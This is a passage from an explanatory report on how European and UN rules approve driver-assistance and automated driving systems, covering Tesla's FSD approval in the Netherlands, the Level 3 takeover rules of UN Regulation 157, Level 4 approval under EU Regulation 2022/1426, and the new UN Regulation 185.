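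The distance is also short for judging serious crashes. Even if there had been none in 1.8 million km, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one per 600,000 km, or one every 50 years for someone who drives 12,000 km a year. Ordinary drivers have serious crashes less often than that, so the distance alone cannot establish equivalence. RDW had to rely on its own tests and on more frequent events, such as hard braking or driver interventions, but it has not published any figures for these.

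In April, RDW concluded that the system was safer than other driver assistance systems, but after the parliamentary questions it called the system "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to the legal test, which requires only equivalent safety.

By the time of the later statement, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD Supervised without what RDW called "any relevant incidents", a term it did not define. The total averages only about 600 km per car, so most owners were still new to the system. Drivers tend to supervise a system less closely as they come to trust it. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, which should help it notice if this happens.

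### Objections from other authorities

Traficom viewed the system favourably overall, finding that it often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. It was mainly concerned about what happens when the system makes a mistake. A driver whose hands are in their lap must first reach for a wheel that may already be turning, while still watching traffic. On a slippery road at speed, this could take too long. Traficom also questioned how the system overtakes on two-way roads with bends and hills, because its cameras need a clear view ahead.

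The most concrete dispute was over speed. A driver can set the system to go up to 50 percent above the detected limit, such as 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Tesla argues that drivers need this when the system misreads a sign, and that a car strictly obeying the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also lets drivers speed deliberately. Misread signs justify a quick way to correct the speed, but they don't explain why the margin has to be so large. ETSC reported in June that Sweden had indicated it might oppose EU recognition over speed limits. ETSC also cited a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

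ETSC asked in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* why ministers should accept a system whose US version was the subject of two federal investigations, one of them into running red lights. RDW says US and European cars use different software, so the two versions are not directly comparable. If that is correct, US crashes are weaker evidence about the European system, but Tesla also cannot use its US safety statistics as strong evidence for it.

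### The new name and the delayed vote

Germany objected to the name "Full Self-Driving". On 7 October its transport minister supported rapid EU-wide approval, and Tesla offered to rename the system, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the system had become Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Tesla kept the old name in the United States. RDW approved the change, which applies to the car's display, the manual and all other information for drivers. The new name describes a Level 2 system better, but the renaming doesn't change the speed setting or the time a driver needs to take back control.

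Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the provisional approval by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that Italy's acceptance in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states. A government that accepts the approval at home need not vote for it in Brussels, and the population requirement makes large countries such as Germany especially important.

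The committee first discussed the application on 5 May. Traficom expected a vote in October, but the agenda for 6 October allowed only 25 minutes to discuss it further (Loupia, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, 2026). In late November the European Commission postponed the next meeting to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). A vote was possible at that meeting, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). As of 5 December 2026 the member states had not voted, so the approval was valid only in the Netherlands and the countries that had accepted it.

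### Level 2 in the United States

Tesla needed no comparable approval in the United States, where no federal standard sets performance requirements for Level 2 driving or driver monitoring. NHTSA oversees these systems mainly by investigating possible defects, with the help of crash reports that manufacturers must submit.

Investigating a driver assistance system after sale can take years. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's older Autopilot system in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and added more driver warnings through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate. Regulation 171 would have required an authority to assess the warnings before sale, though the authority might not have found them inadequate.

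American standards must be objective, so NHTSA could not simply copy the European text. A duty to "aim to" avoid collisions would probably fail this requirement because the result would depend on an assessor's opinion, although a fixed limit, such as a warning within five seconds, could meet it.

### The "Level 2 loophole"

Critics in Europe and the United States object that a manufacturer can avoid the stricter rules for automated driving by requiring a person to supervise a system that does nearly all the driving. The driver remains legally responsible when the system makes a mistake. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the council's automation specialist Frank Mütze says the UN amendments create "a grey zone" between assistance and automation. ETSC argues that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails and then intervening within a split second.

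Manufacturers reply that Level 2 is the accurate classification. Their systems still make errors that the systems themselves may not detect, and Tesla's manual warns of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. Calling such a system Level 3 would tell drivers that they could stop watching. Manufacturers also argue that an attentive driver with a capable system is safer than a driver alone, and that waiting for full automation would give up that benefit.

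The reply is convincing on classification, but it does not establish that drivers can supervise the system well enough. That is harder to show for a system that works hands-free in a city than for one limited to motorways. The evidence would have to come from ordinary owners after months of use, not from test drivers. Tesla's monthly reports to RDW could supply some of it if RDW published the results.

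## What do European rules require of Level 3 systems?

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so the rules must cover both how the system drives and how it returns control to the driver. The main rule is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems. It is a Level 3 rule, although some law-firm summaries list it with driver assistance, perhaps because of its name. While the system is active, it must manage every situation, including its own failures. The regulation calls the fallback user "the driver".

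### Roads, speed and distance

A driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over.

The original text took effect on 22 January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which mostly restricted the system to traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the 01 series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023. The system can operate above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself when it has to stop because the driver has not responded.

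Faster systems also need longer-range forward sensors, which must reach at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, so a 150-metre range leaves roughly half a second to detect the obstacle and start braking. On a slippery road the system has to reduce its speed.

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead by multiplying the car's speed by a time gap. The gap rises from 1.0 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. Buses and heavier lorries need 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h, or 40 metres. Above 60 km/h, national traffic rules apply. The system must also avoid hitting a vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the distance.

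The lane-change rule works like the one for Level 2, except in the speed the system must assume for a vehicle beyond the range of its rear sensors. A Level 2 system assumes that the vehicle is travelling at the speed limit. A Level 3 system must assume 30 km/h above the limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For a car travelling at 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, this raises the required rear range from about 43 metres to about 81 metres.

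Even 160 km/h is too low an assumption for German motorways without a speed limit. If a car approached at 200 km/h, the sensors would need a range of nearly 170 metres. In June 2025, WP.29 adopted a supplement that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

### Emergencies and the cut-in formula

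Braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The system may also swerve, but it may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear and if swerving is at least as safe as braking. The system carries on driving once the danger has passed.

When driving at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses its path at 5 km/h or less in plain view. At higher speeds, it only needs strategies to reduce the chance of a collision, so the regulation does not guarantee that a car travelling at 130 km/h will avoid someone who has got out of a broken-down vehicle.

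The rule for a vehicle that cuts in is more exact. The system must avoid a collision if

**TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s**

Here v is the closing speed, or how much faster the automated car is travelling than the other vehicle, and TTC is the time to collision, or the gap divided by v. Measurements are taken when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

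The formula comes from braking physics. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v² / (2 × 6) to lose a closing speed of v. Dividing that distance by v gives a time to collision, v / (2 × 6). The other 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before full braking.

| Closing speed | Braking term | Minimum TTC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.83 s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.67 s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

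If the automated car is travelling at 116 km/h and a lorry pulls out in front of it at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 10 m/s. With a gap of 15 metres, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the system must avoid the lorry. With a gap of 10 metres, it is 1.0 second and the system no longer has an absolute duty to avoid the lorry, but it must still try to reduce the risk and may not switch itself off.

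### The reference driver

For situations without a fixed limit, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. As guidance, the regulation offers two models of such a driver, which cover three motorway situations: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The regulation treats a crash as preventable if the modelled driver could have avoided it.

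In the first model, the driver responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. The driver notices the other vehicle once its centre has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow.
4. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the brakes act, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres under full braking. The modelled driver therefore needs about 17 metres, or 1.7 seconds, after judging the risk. The cut-in formula measures time from a later point, when the other vehicle is already over the line. If a car 1.9 metres wide drifts at 1 m/s from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, the modelled driver would need nearly 1.4 seconds from that point. The formula allows the system 1.18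 seconds, so the requirement for the system is slightly stricter here.

The second model assumes that the driver can anticipate danger and brake gently. It gives the gap two scores, each running from 0, where comfortable braking at 4 m/s² is enough, to 1, where even 6 m/s² is not. The first score allows for the other vehicle braking hard, and the other, more urgent score uses the vehicles' current movement. If the first score is one half and the urgent score is still 0, the driver brakes at 2 m/s². If the urgent score reaches one half, the driver brakes at 5 m/s². Anyone can repeat the calculation with a public software version.

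In both models, the driver can brake but not steer, and the parameters assume good grip. A real driver may expect a cut-in because a slip road is ending or another driver has started indicating, but the models respond only to position and speed. They do not cover pedestrians, debris or a motorcyclist riding between lanes, or account for the risk that hard braking will cause a crash behind. The worked examples for the first model stop at 60 km/h, although the regulation now covers speeds up to 130 km/h. A system could therefore match the models in all three situations and still drive badly through roadworks, so the approval authority has to assess how it drives there from the safety documents and its own tests.

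### The request to take over

If the system cannot continue past a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must prompt the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or heavy rain, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so immediately after a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

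The request to take over starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. At the same moment, the car's own screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include vibration. The system keeps driving throughout, though it may slow down. If the driver has still not taken over, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request started. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

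At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. It then needs at least another 160 metres to stop, because the system should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² during this manoeuvre. The request must therefore come more than half a kilometre before a motorway exit.

The car must stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach. For a slower system without automatic lane changes, that is the car's own lane. The driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

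To confirm that the driver can take over, the system must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If it does not, it warns the driver and, after at most 15 seconds, issues a request to take over. The driver may read or watch a film but may not sleep. Leaving the seat for more than one second also triggers a request to take over.

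### How long drivers need

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel quickly, but they need longer to understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. The participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

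*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds while watching the system and 6.1 seconds while reading a newspaper. The slowest person in each condition took more than 20 seconds.

In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. They did better when handovers came at regular, predictable intervals.

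These were small studies, and simulators lack real danger. People also respond faster in an emergency than when they have no reason to hurry. Even so, the results suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel but not for all of them to know what is happening around the car.

The ten seconds also don't protect a driver who takes over too quickly. Regulation 157 allows the system to switch off during a takeover request once the driver holds the wheel and seems attentive, and looking mainly at the road ahead can count as attentive. A driver could therefore put down a book, look up and take control after three seconds without having noticed a fast car in the next lane.

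### The October 2026 change requests

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter handover rules in October 2026. Their change requests, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend the new UN texts on automated driving systems, Regulation 185 and GTR 26, but not Regulation 157.

Under the new texts, the user should be "suitably engaged" before the system gives up control. The change requests would require the user to be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of touching the steering wheel. The system could count looks at several areas relevant to driving, such as the mirrors, instead of the single area in the current wording. The user would also need to have responded appropriately to the handover.

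The requests would also specify when deactivation begins. A manufacturer could warn people early, with a message such as "prepare to drive in two minutes", without starting deactivation. Once deactivation began, the system would have to give a visual signal and a sound or vibration until deactivation ended, with stronger warnings if the user was slow to re-engage. It would also have to suspend films and similar activities provided by the car, as Regulation 157 already requires.

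During the handover, the system would keep the car under safe control and gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the user took over. It could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. If time ran out and the user was not suitably engaged, the system would cancel the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. It would do the same if there was too little time for a handover. If the user had asked to drive, the system could instead keep driving and explain why it had cancelled.

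These changes would help when a driver grabs the wheel too soon, because holding it would no longer be enough to take over. They would still not show whether the driver has understood the traffic, although an appropriate response is better evidence of this than a glance at the road. During a gradual handover, the driver may not know how much of the steering the system is still doing. A system that refuses more handovers will also stop more often, sometimes in a live lane.

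As of 5 December 2026, these were only proposals. The UN group taking over the work was due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December. Under its draft terms of reference, it has until January 2029 to deliver amendments.

### Regulation 157 alongside the new regulation

Regulation 157 will remain available after Regulation 185 takes effect. A proposed supplement would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it is already approved as a feature under Regulation 185. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent this proposal to WP.29 for a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). With the exemption, a manufacturer could seek approval for a motorway system under either the fixed limits of Regulation 157 or the broader Regulation 185.

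The working party has since approved another amendment to Regulation 157, and a WP.29 vote is planned for March 2027. The amendment covers systems that will operate in several countries, each with its own traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the July draft would require the authority handling the application to consult the other countries' authorities at least 30 days before granting approval. Those authorities would have 30 days to comment on how the first authority interprets the regulation.

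### Who is responsible under German law?

National law, not Regulation 157, decides who pays for a crash. Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered this kind of system since 2017. Under the Act, a person who activates the system and uses it to control the car is still the driver. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over immediately when the system signals, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used properly, for instance after a tyre bursts. The Act does not specify a number of seconds for taking over, so the ten seconds in Regulation 157 are not a legal grace period.

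If the system hits another car while the driver is reading, and there was no takeover request or obvious problem, the driver has probably done nothing wrong. The victim can still claim from the vehicle's keeper, who is liable regardless of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The Act doubles the usual limit on this liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries caused through the use of such a system. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

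German law does not automatically transfer all liability for accidents to the manufacturer when its system is driving, though the manufacturer may well end up paying. Press reports often simplify this. For example, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a post on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, states that Mercedes-Benz bears full responsibility for accidents while its system is driving.

Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each activation, deactivation and request to take over, because lawyers and insurers need to know whether the driver or the system was driving. The timestamps only have to be accurate to within one second, so people could still dispute who was driving if the driver took over just before the impact.

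### Which cars reached the market?

Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in March 2024 as a €6,000 option. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* listed the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS as the only cars on sale in Germany with a Level 3 option. BMW's system worked at speeds up to 60 km/h and the Mercedes system at speeds up to 95 km/h.

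Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class in January 2026 and later from the revised EQS, and BMW dropped its Level 3 option from the 7 Series facelift that spring. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW again cited weak demand in November but said it was continuing development. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its own Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it before selling it in any car, reportedly because of cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand (凤凰网, *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*, 2026).

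The reasons reported for BMW and Mercedes were also mainly commercial. BMW's system did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C, and BMWBLOG reported that demand never reached a profitable level. In the United States, Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Customers there paid $2,500 a year on top of the price of the equipment, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes also blamed the difficulty of certifying the system state by state.

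*BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) argues that BMW's explanation was incomplete and that the company had managed the handover problem without solving it. This may be right, but a system that works only in slow traffic and good weather would be hard to sell for €6,000 even with a perfect handover.

Regulation 157 had permitted 130 km/h for three years by the time Mercedes and BMW withdrew their systems, but neither system had gone above 95 km/h in Germany, so the legal limit was not what kept them slower. Going faster requires longer-range sensors and automatic lane changes, and the manufacturer also takes on more risk if the system fails.

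Supervised systems avoid much of this expense, and both companies are now concentrating on Level 2 systems that work on more roads. This makes concerns about Level 2 supervision more pressing, because buyers who might have had a Level 3 car will be supervising a capable Level 2 system instead. Mercedes technology chief Jörg Burzer said in November that the company planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, 凤凰网 reported. He expected production cars after 2030. Mercedes is already testing S-Class prototypes as driverless taxis on public roads in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese software company Momenta.

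## How can a driverless vehicle be approved in the European Union today?

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in Hamburg needs two kinds of permission. First, an approval authority must approve the vehicle type. It can do so under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's requirements for Level 4 systems. German authorities then decide where the taxis may operate and who must supervise them. Member states together may register no more than 1,500 taxis of that type a year.

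### Three permitted uses

Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, such as robotaxis and shuttles. It also covers "hub-to-hub" trips on a fixed route, such as a lorry running between two depots, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. A private car that could drive itself anywhere would not fit any of these uses.

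Some of these vehicles have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. This avoids a problem with Level 3, where someone who has been reading may have to take control of a moving car.

People outside the vehicle may help it but may not drive it. If the vehicle has stopped behind an obstacle, a remote operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place at up to 6 km/h. A company whose staff steer cars over a video link therefore cannot use this regulation.

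### How the system must drive

The system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in and recognise when it is about to leave its ODD. At the edge of the ODD, or after a serious failure, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Passengers must be able to ask it to stop. If a collision puts lives at risk whatever the system does, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its passengers.

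Some requirements have exact limits. For vehicles that cut in, the formula works like the one in UN Regulation 157 but allows 0.25 seconds for delay before full braking, instead of 0.35. The driverless vehicle therefore has to cope with slightly tighter cut-ins. If it carries standing or unbelted passengers, the formula assumes much gentler braking, at 2.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², because hard braking would throw them forward:

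| Closing speed | Belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4 m gap) | 1.32 s (7 m gap) |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s (20 m gap) | 3.05 s (42 m gap) |

The duty to avoid a collision applies only above these values. A shuttle with standing passengers may therefore hit a car that cuts in 30 metres ahead at a closing speed of 50 km/h without breaking this rule, but a robotaxi with belted passengers must avoid the collision. For pedestrians and cyclists, the assumed braking is 6 m/s² for both vehicles.

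In towns and on country roads, the system must avoid pedestrians at speeds up to 60 km/h, as at Level 3, and must also avoid cyclists who cross in plain view at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the system must reduce the speed of impact by at least 20 km/h. At junctions, it may pull out only if drivers with priority would have enough time to respond, assuming they take 1.5 seconds to react and brake no harder than 3 m/s².

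These scenarios are only a minimum. The manufacturer must work out what else could reasonably happen within the ODD, including component failures and lost connections to remote staff, and document how it chose the scenarios.

### What the authority examines

The authority receives a description of the system and a formal documentation package. The most sensitive material, including the detailed hazard analysis, can stay at the manufacturer's premises, where the authority may inspect it. The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the system matches the documents.

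The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no more risk than a human-driven vehicle doing similar work. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis, each driving 12 hours a day, would take about 18 months to drive ten million hours. A small fleet therefore cannot show that it meets the target just by going a few months without a death.

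The target is also optional. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published voluntary guidance on the regulation. In this guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain that the manufacturer chooses the measure and the comparison and must justify both. They suggest comparing robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses and hub-to-hub vehicles with lorries. Where good data are missing, they accept expert judgement but recommend a stricter target to allow for the uncertainty. They also warn that crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest, so matching the average may be too low a standard.

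This flexibility is sensible for a shuttle on a new kind of route, where there is no close human equivalent. It also lets two authorities approve similar vehicles against different targets.

The tests cover lane changes, roundabouts, roadworks, police signals and a right turn across a cyclist's path, where these fall within the ODD. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position and road curvature. Testers also simulate component faults. One test checks that the vehicle does not brake hard for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Simulation can provide supporting evidence but cannot replace the required track and road tests.

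Under the regulation, the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests". In a second addendum to the guidance, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) expect the manufacturer to carry out most of the tests, while the authority checks the evidence and selects which tests to run or watch. The authority must do some physical testing, but it decides how much. This seems a lighter duty than the regulation's wording suggests, and where the two conflict, the regulation prevails.

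Under the addendum, if the company has approval for Hamburg and wants to expand its service to Lyon, the authority must amend the approval and may require more tests. The manufacturer needs evidence that the system follows French traffic rules, but the authority does not have to test it in France.

### Audits and reports

The manufacturer must also pass an audit of its safety management system before approval. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and a manufacturer that loses it can also lose its vehicle approval. Manufacturers previously had to make arrangements only with suppliers, but since March 2026 they have had to make them with every organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy the system, including service providers. This matters for robotaxis because one company may write the software, another build the car and a third run the service.

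Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to make three kinds of report:

- It must report serious collisions, defined much as in the Level 2 rules, without delay.
- Within one month, it must report problems it needs to fix, such as a vehicle driving outside its ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary.
- Every year, it must report on the fleet's overall performance, with figures per hour or per kilometre, and show whether the vehicles are as safe as the approval assumed.

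Under this regulation, damage to vehicles or property can also make a collision serious, but only above "a certain threshold", which is not specified. Manufacturers could therefore differ over which minor crashes to report. Under the 2024 guidance, they should send the first notice even if details are missing, and find the cause within the month.

### Why only 1,500 a year?

The limit comes from the EU's small-series scheme, which exempts fully automated vehicles from some of the ordinary type-approval rules. It let manufacturers start selling small numbers of these vehicles before the EU had rewritten those rules. In a presentation, DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, called the scheme a first step towards approval in large series.

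The limit of 1,500 vehicles applies to each type and each year, so a company could register 4,500 vehicles of one type over three years. In a 2025 parliamentary question, a member of the European Parliament put the number of highly automated vehicles on US roads at about 1,000, so the limit was not yet restricting operations on that scale. It matters more to a carmaker deciding whether to build a factory line, because development costs are hard to recover from 1,500 sales a year.

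The Commission originally planned to have rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In May 2025, it said it planned to lift the production limit for valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026 (European Commission, 2025).

### What changed for valet parking

The valet-parking rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), entered into force on 24 March 2026, a few months late. The Commission explained that UN steering and braking rules now allowed for vehicles with both manual and automated modes, so cars with valet parking could meet the ordinary whole-vehicle requirements. Delegated Regulation 2026/1188 then added valet parking to the whole-vehicle list in June.

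The new rules allow unlimited numbers of vehicles but in return are stricter about collisions. The speed limit is 30 km/h, and the system must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path, without the exceptions that apply on the road. Testers place a small object behind bends and at the top and bottom of ramps. They also cover sensors, cut the wireless connection and create faults in the car park's equipment. The manufacturer remains responsible even if the car relies on the car park's cameras.

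The regulation defines the test object as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, so the manufacturer decides how small the object is. A system that has trouble detecting toddlers could therefore face an easier test. The duty to avoid all collisions still applies, and the authority can demand extra tests, so a careful authority can correct for this. The regulation separately calls for special attention to children and prams.

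Some headlines suggested a broader change than the law made. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) correctly reports that the limit was removed for valet parking. The limit still applies to robotaxis, shuttles and hub-to-hub lorries. In June, Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026) reported that the EU wanted to speed up the introduction of robotaxis, but that is a policy aim. At the end of August, EUR-Lex still listed the March version of Regulation 2022/1426 as current. Neither the 2026 acts described here nor the UN regulation adopted on 24 June 2026, which is not yet in force, lifts the limit for robotaxis.

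### Permission to operate in Germany

EU approval does not give a company the right to start a taxi service. Regulation 2022/1426 leaves member states free to regulate driverless vehicles in traffic and local transport, and does not oblige them to set aside any area for these vehicles. Ciuffo and colleagues' 2025 addendum advises local authorities not to repeat the vehicle assessment, but they may ask the operator to show that the service as a whole is safe.

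Germany has had its own law on Level 4 vehicles since July 2021, a year before the EU regulation. Under the German procedure, a company goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the federal authority, the KBA, for an operating permit for the vehicle. This permit is national and does not give access to other member states.
2. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, asks the authority responsible under state law to approve a defined operating area. A vehicle may be suitable for one district but not for another with tram tracks or a difficult junction.
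3. The keeper registers the vehicle and insures it. The insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.
4. The keeper provides a technical supervisor and arranges regular checks and maintenance.

The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the automated system from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane, the system may propose crossing a solid line to get past, and the supervisor checks the situation and approves or rejects the manoeuvre. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, so one person may be able to supervise several. The law does not set a fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, so the safety of a large fleet depends partly on how often several vehicles need help at the same time.

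Vehicles still in development can use a separate KBA testing permit. Passenger trials in Darmstadt and the Offenbach district began in 2025 with safety drivers aboard. Such a trial does not show that the KBA considers the vehicle ready to drive without a safety driver.

### How France differs

Germany approves the vehicle and the area in separate steps, while France assesses the vehicles, the route and the remote equipment together as one automated transport system. In France, an independent approved body reviews the safety file, and the organiser of the transport service decides whether to put the system into operation. Assessing everything together makes it easier to spot problems that come from the combination, such as poor mobile coverage at a junction where vehicles often need help, but a company has to repeat more of the work for each new route.

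France is also more specific about remote staff. According to DGITM (2024), a remote operator must be authorised and hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle. An August 2022 decree separates the operator, who carries out interventions, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures.

These differences limit the value of a single European approval. The Joint Research Centre's *Implementation of EU 2022/1426* notes that member states should amend their national laws to accommodate the EU rules. Until they do, a robotaxi with EU approval may be allowed to operate in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

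### Driverless services so far

Several European vehicles have operated on roads or in car parks without a safety driver, under different national rules:

| Place | Authority and date | Legal route | Vehicles | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jönköping, Sweden | Swedish Transport Agency, March 2019 | National trial permit | One electric lorry without a cab | None; a remote operator supervised |
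| Toulouse, France | French transport and environment ministries, 2021 | National trial authorisation | One EasyMile shuttle | None |
| Stuttgart Airport, Germany | KBA, November 2022 | German Level 4 law | Customers' own Mercedes cars, with no fixed fleet | None |

The conditions were very limited. Einride's lorry in Jönköping crossed, at very low speed, a short stretch of public road between a warehouse and a terminal. The Toulouse shuttle ran for about 600 metres on a medical campus. In Stuttgart, Bosch sensors in the car park guide suitably equipped S-Class and EQS cars to a space after the driver has got out.

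None of the three used Regulation 2022/1426, and two of them began before it existed. All three show that national authorities were willing to allow driverless operation in simple surroundings, but they provide little evidence about a robotaxi in city traffic.

City services are developing later. Digital Journal's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026), an AFP report from June, expected trials across Europe to start within months, seven years behind schedule. By September, Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) was describing rapid growth. However, the number of cities is a poor measure of approval, because it can include both trials with a safety driver and services with an empty driver's seat as "autonomous".

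## What does the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving require?

The European rules described so far treat a motorway system and a robotaxi separately. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two texts that cover both. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and its counterpart, GTR 26, is for all certification systems. They apply to every ADS at Level 3 or above in cars, vans, buses and lorries. Regulation 185 also covers some light four-wheeled vehicles.

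UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 set largely the same technical requirements. The manufacturer must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer shows this through a safety management system and a documented safety case. Under Regulation 185, the type-approval authority assesses both with help from its technical service. GTR 26 refers instead to an "assessor" designated by each country, because it must also work in countries where no authority approves vehicles before sale.

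### Normal driving, critical situations and failures

The main driving rule is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft. The system must also follow traffic law and detect and respond to anything relevant to its driving. In a critical situation, such as another driver running a red light, it must avoid a collision if it can and otherwise aim to make it less severe.

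After a serious failure, or at the edge of the ODD, the requirements depend on the type of feature. An "ADSF-1" feature has a fallback user who may take over, while an "ADSF-2" feature must handle the situation without one. Part of the draft guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard when stopping. In April, SAE International proposed a correction under which both types must aim to stop in a place that is safe and permitted by traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

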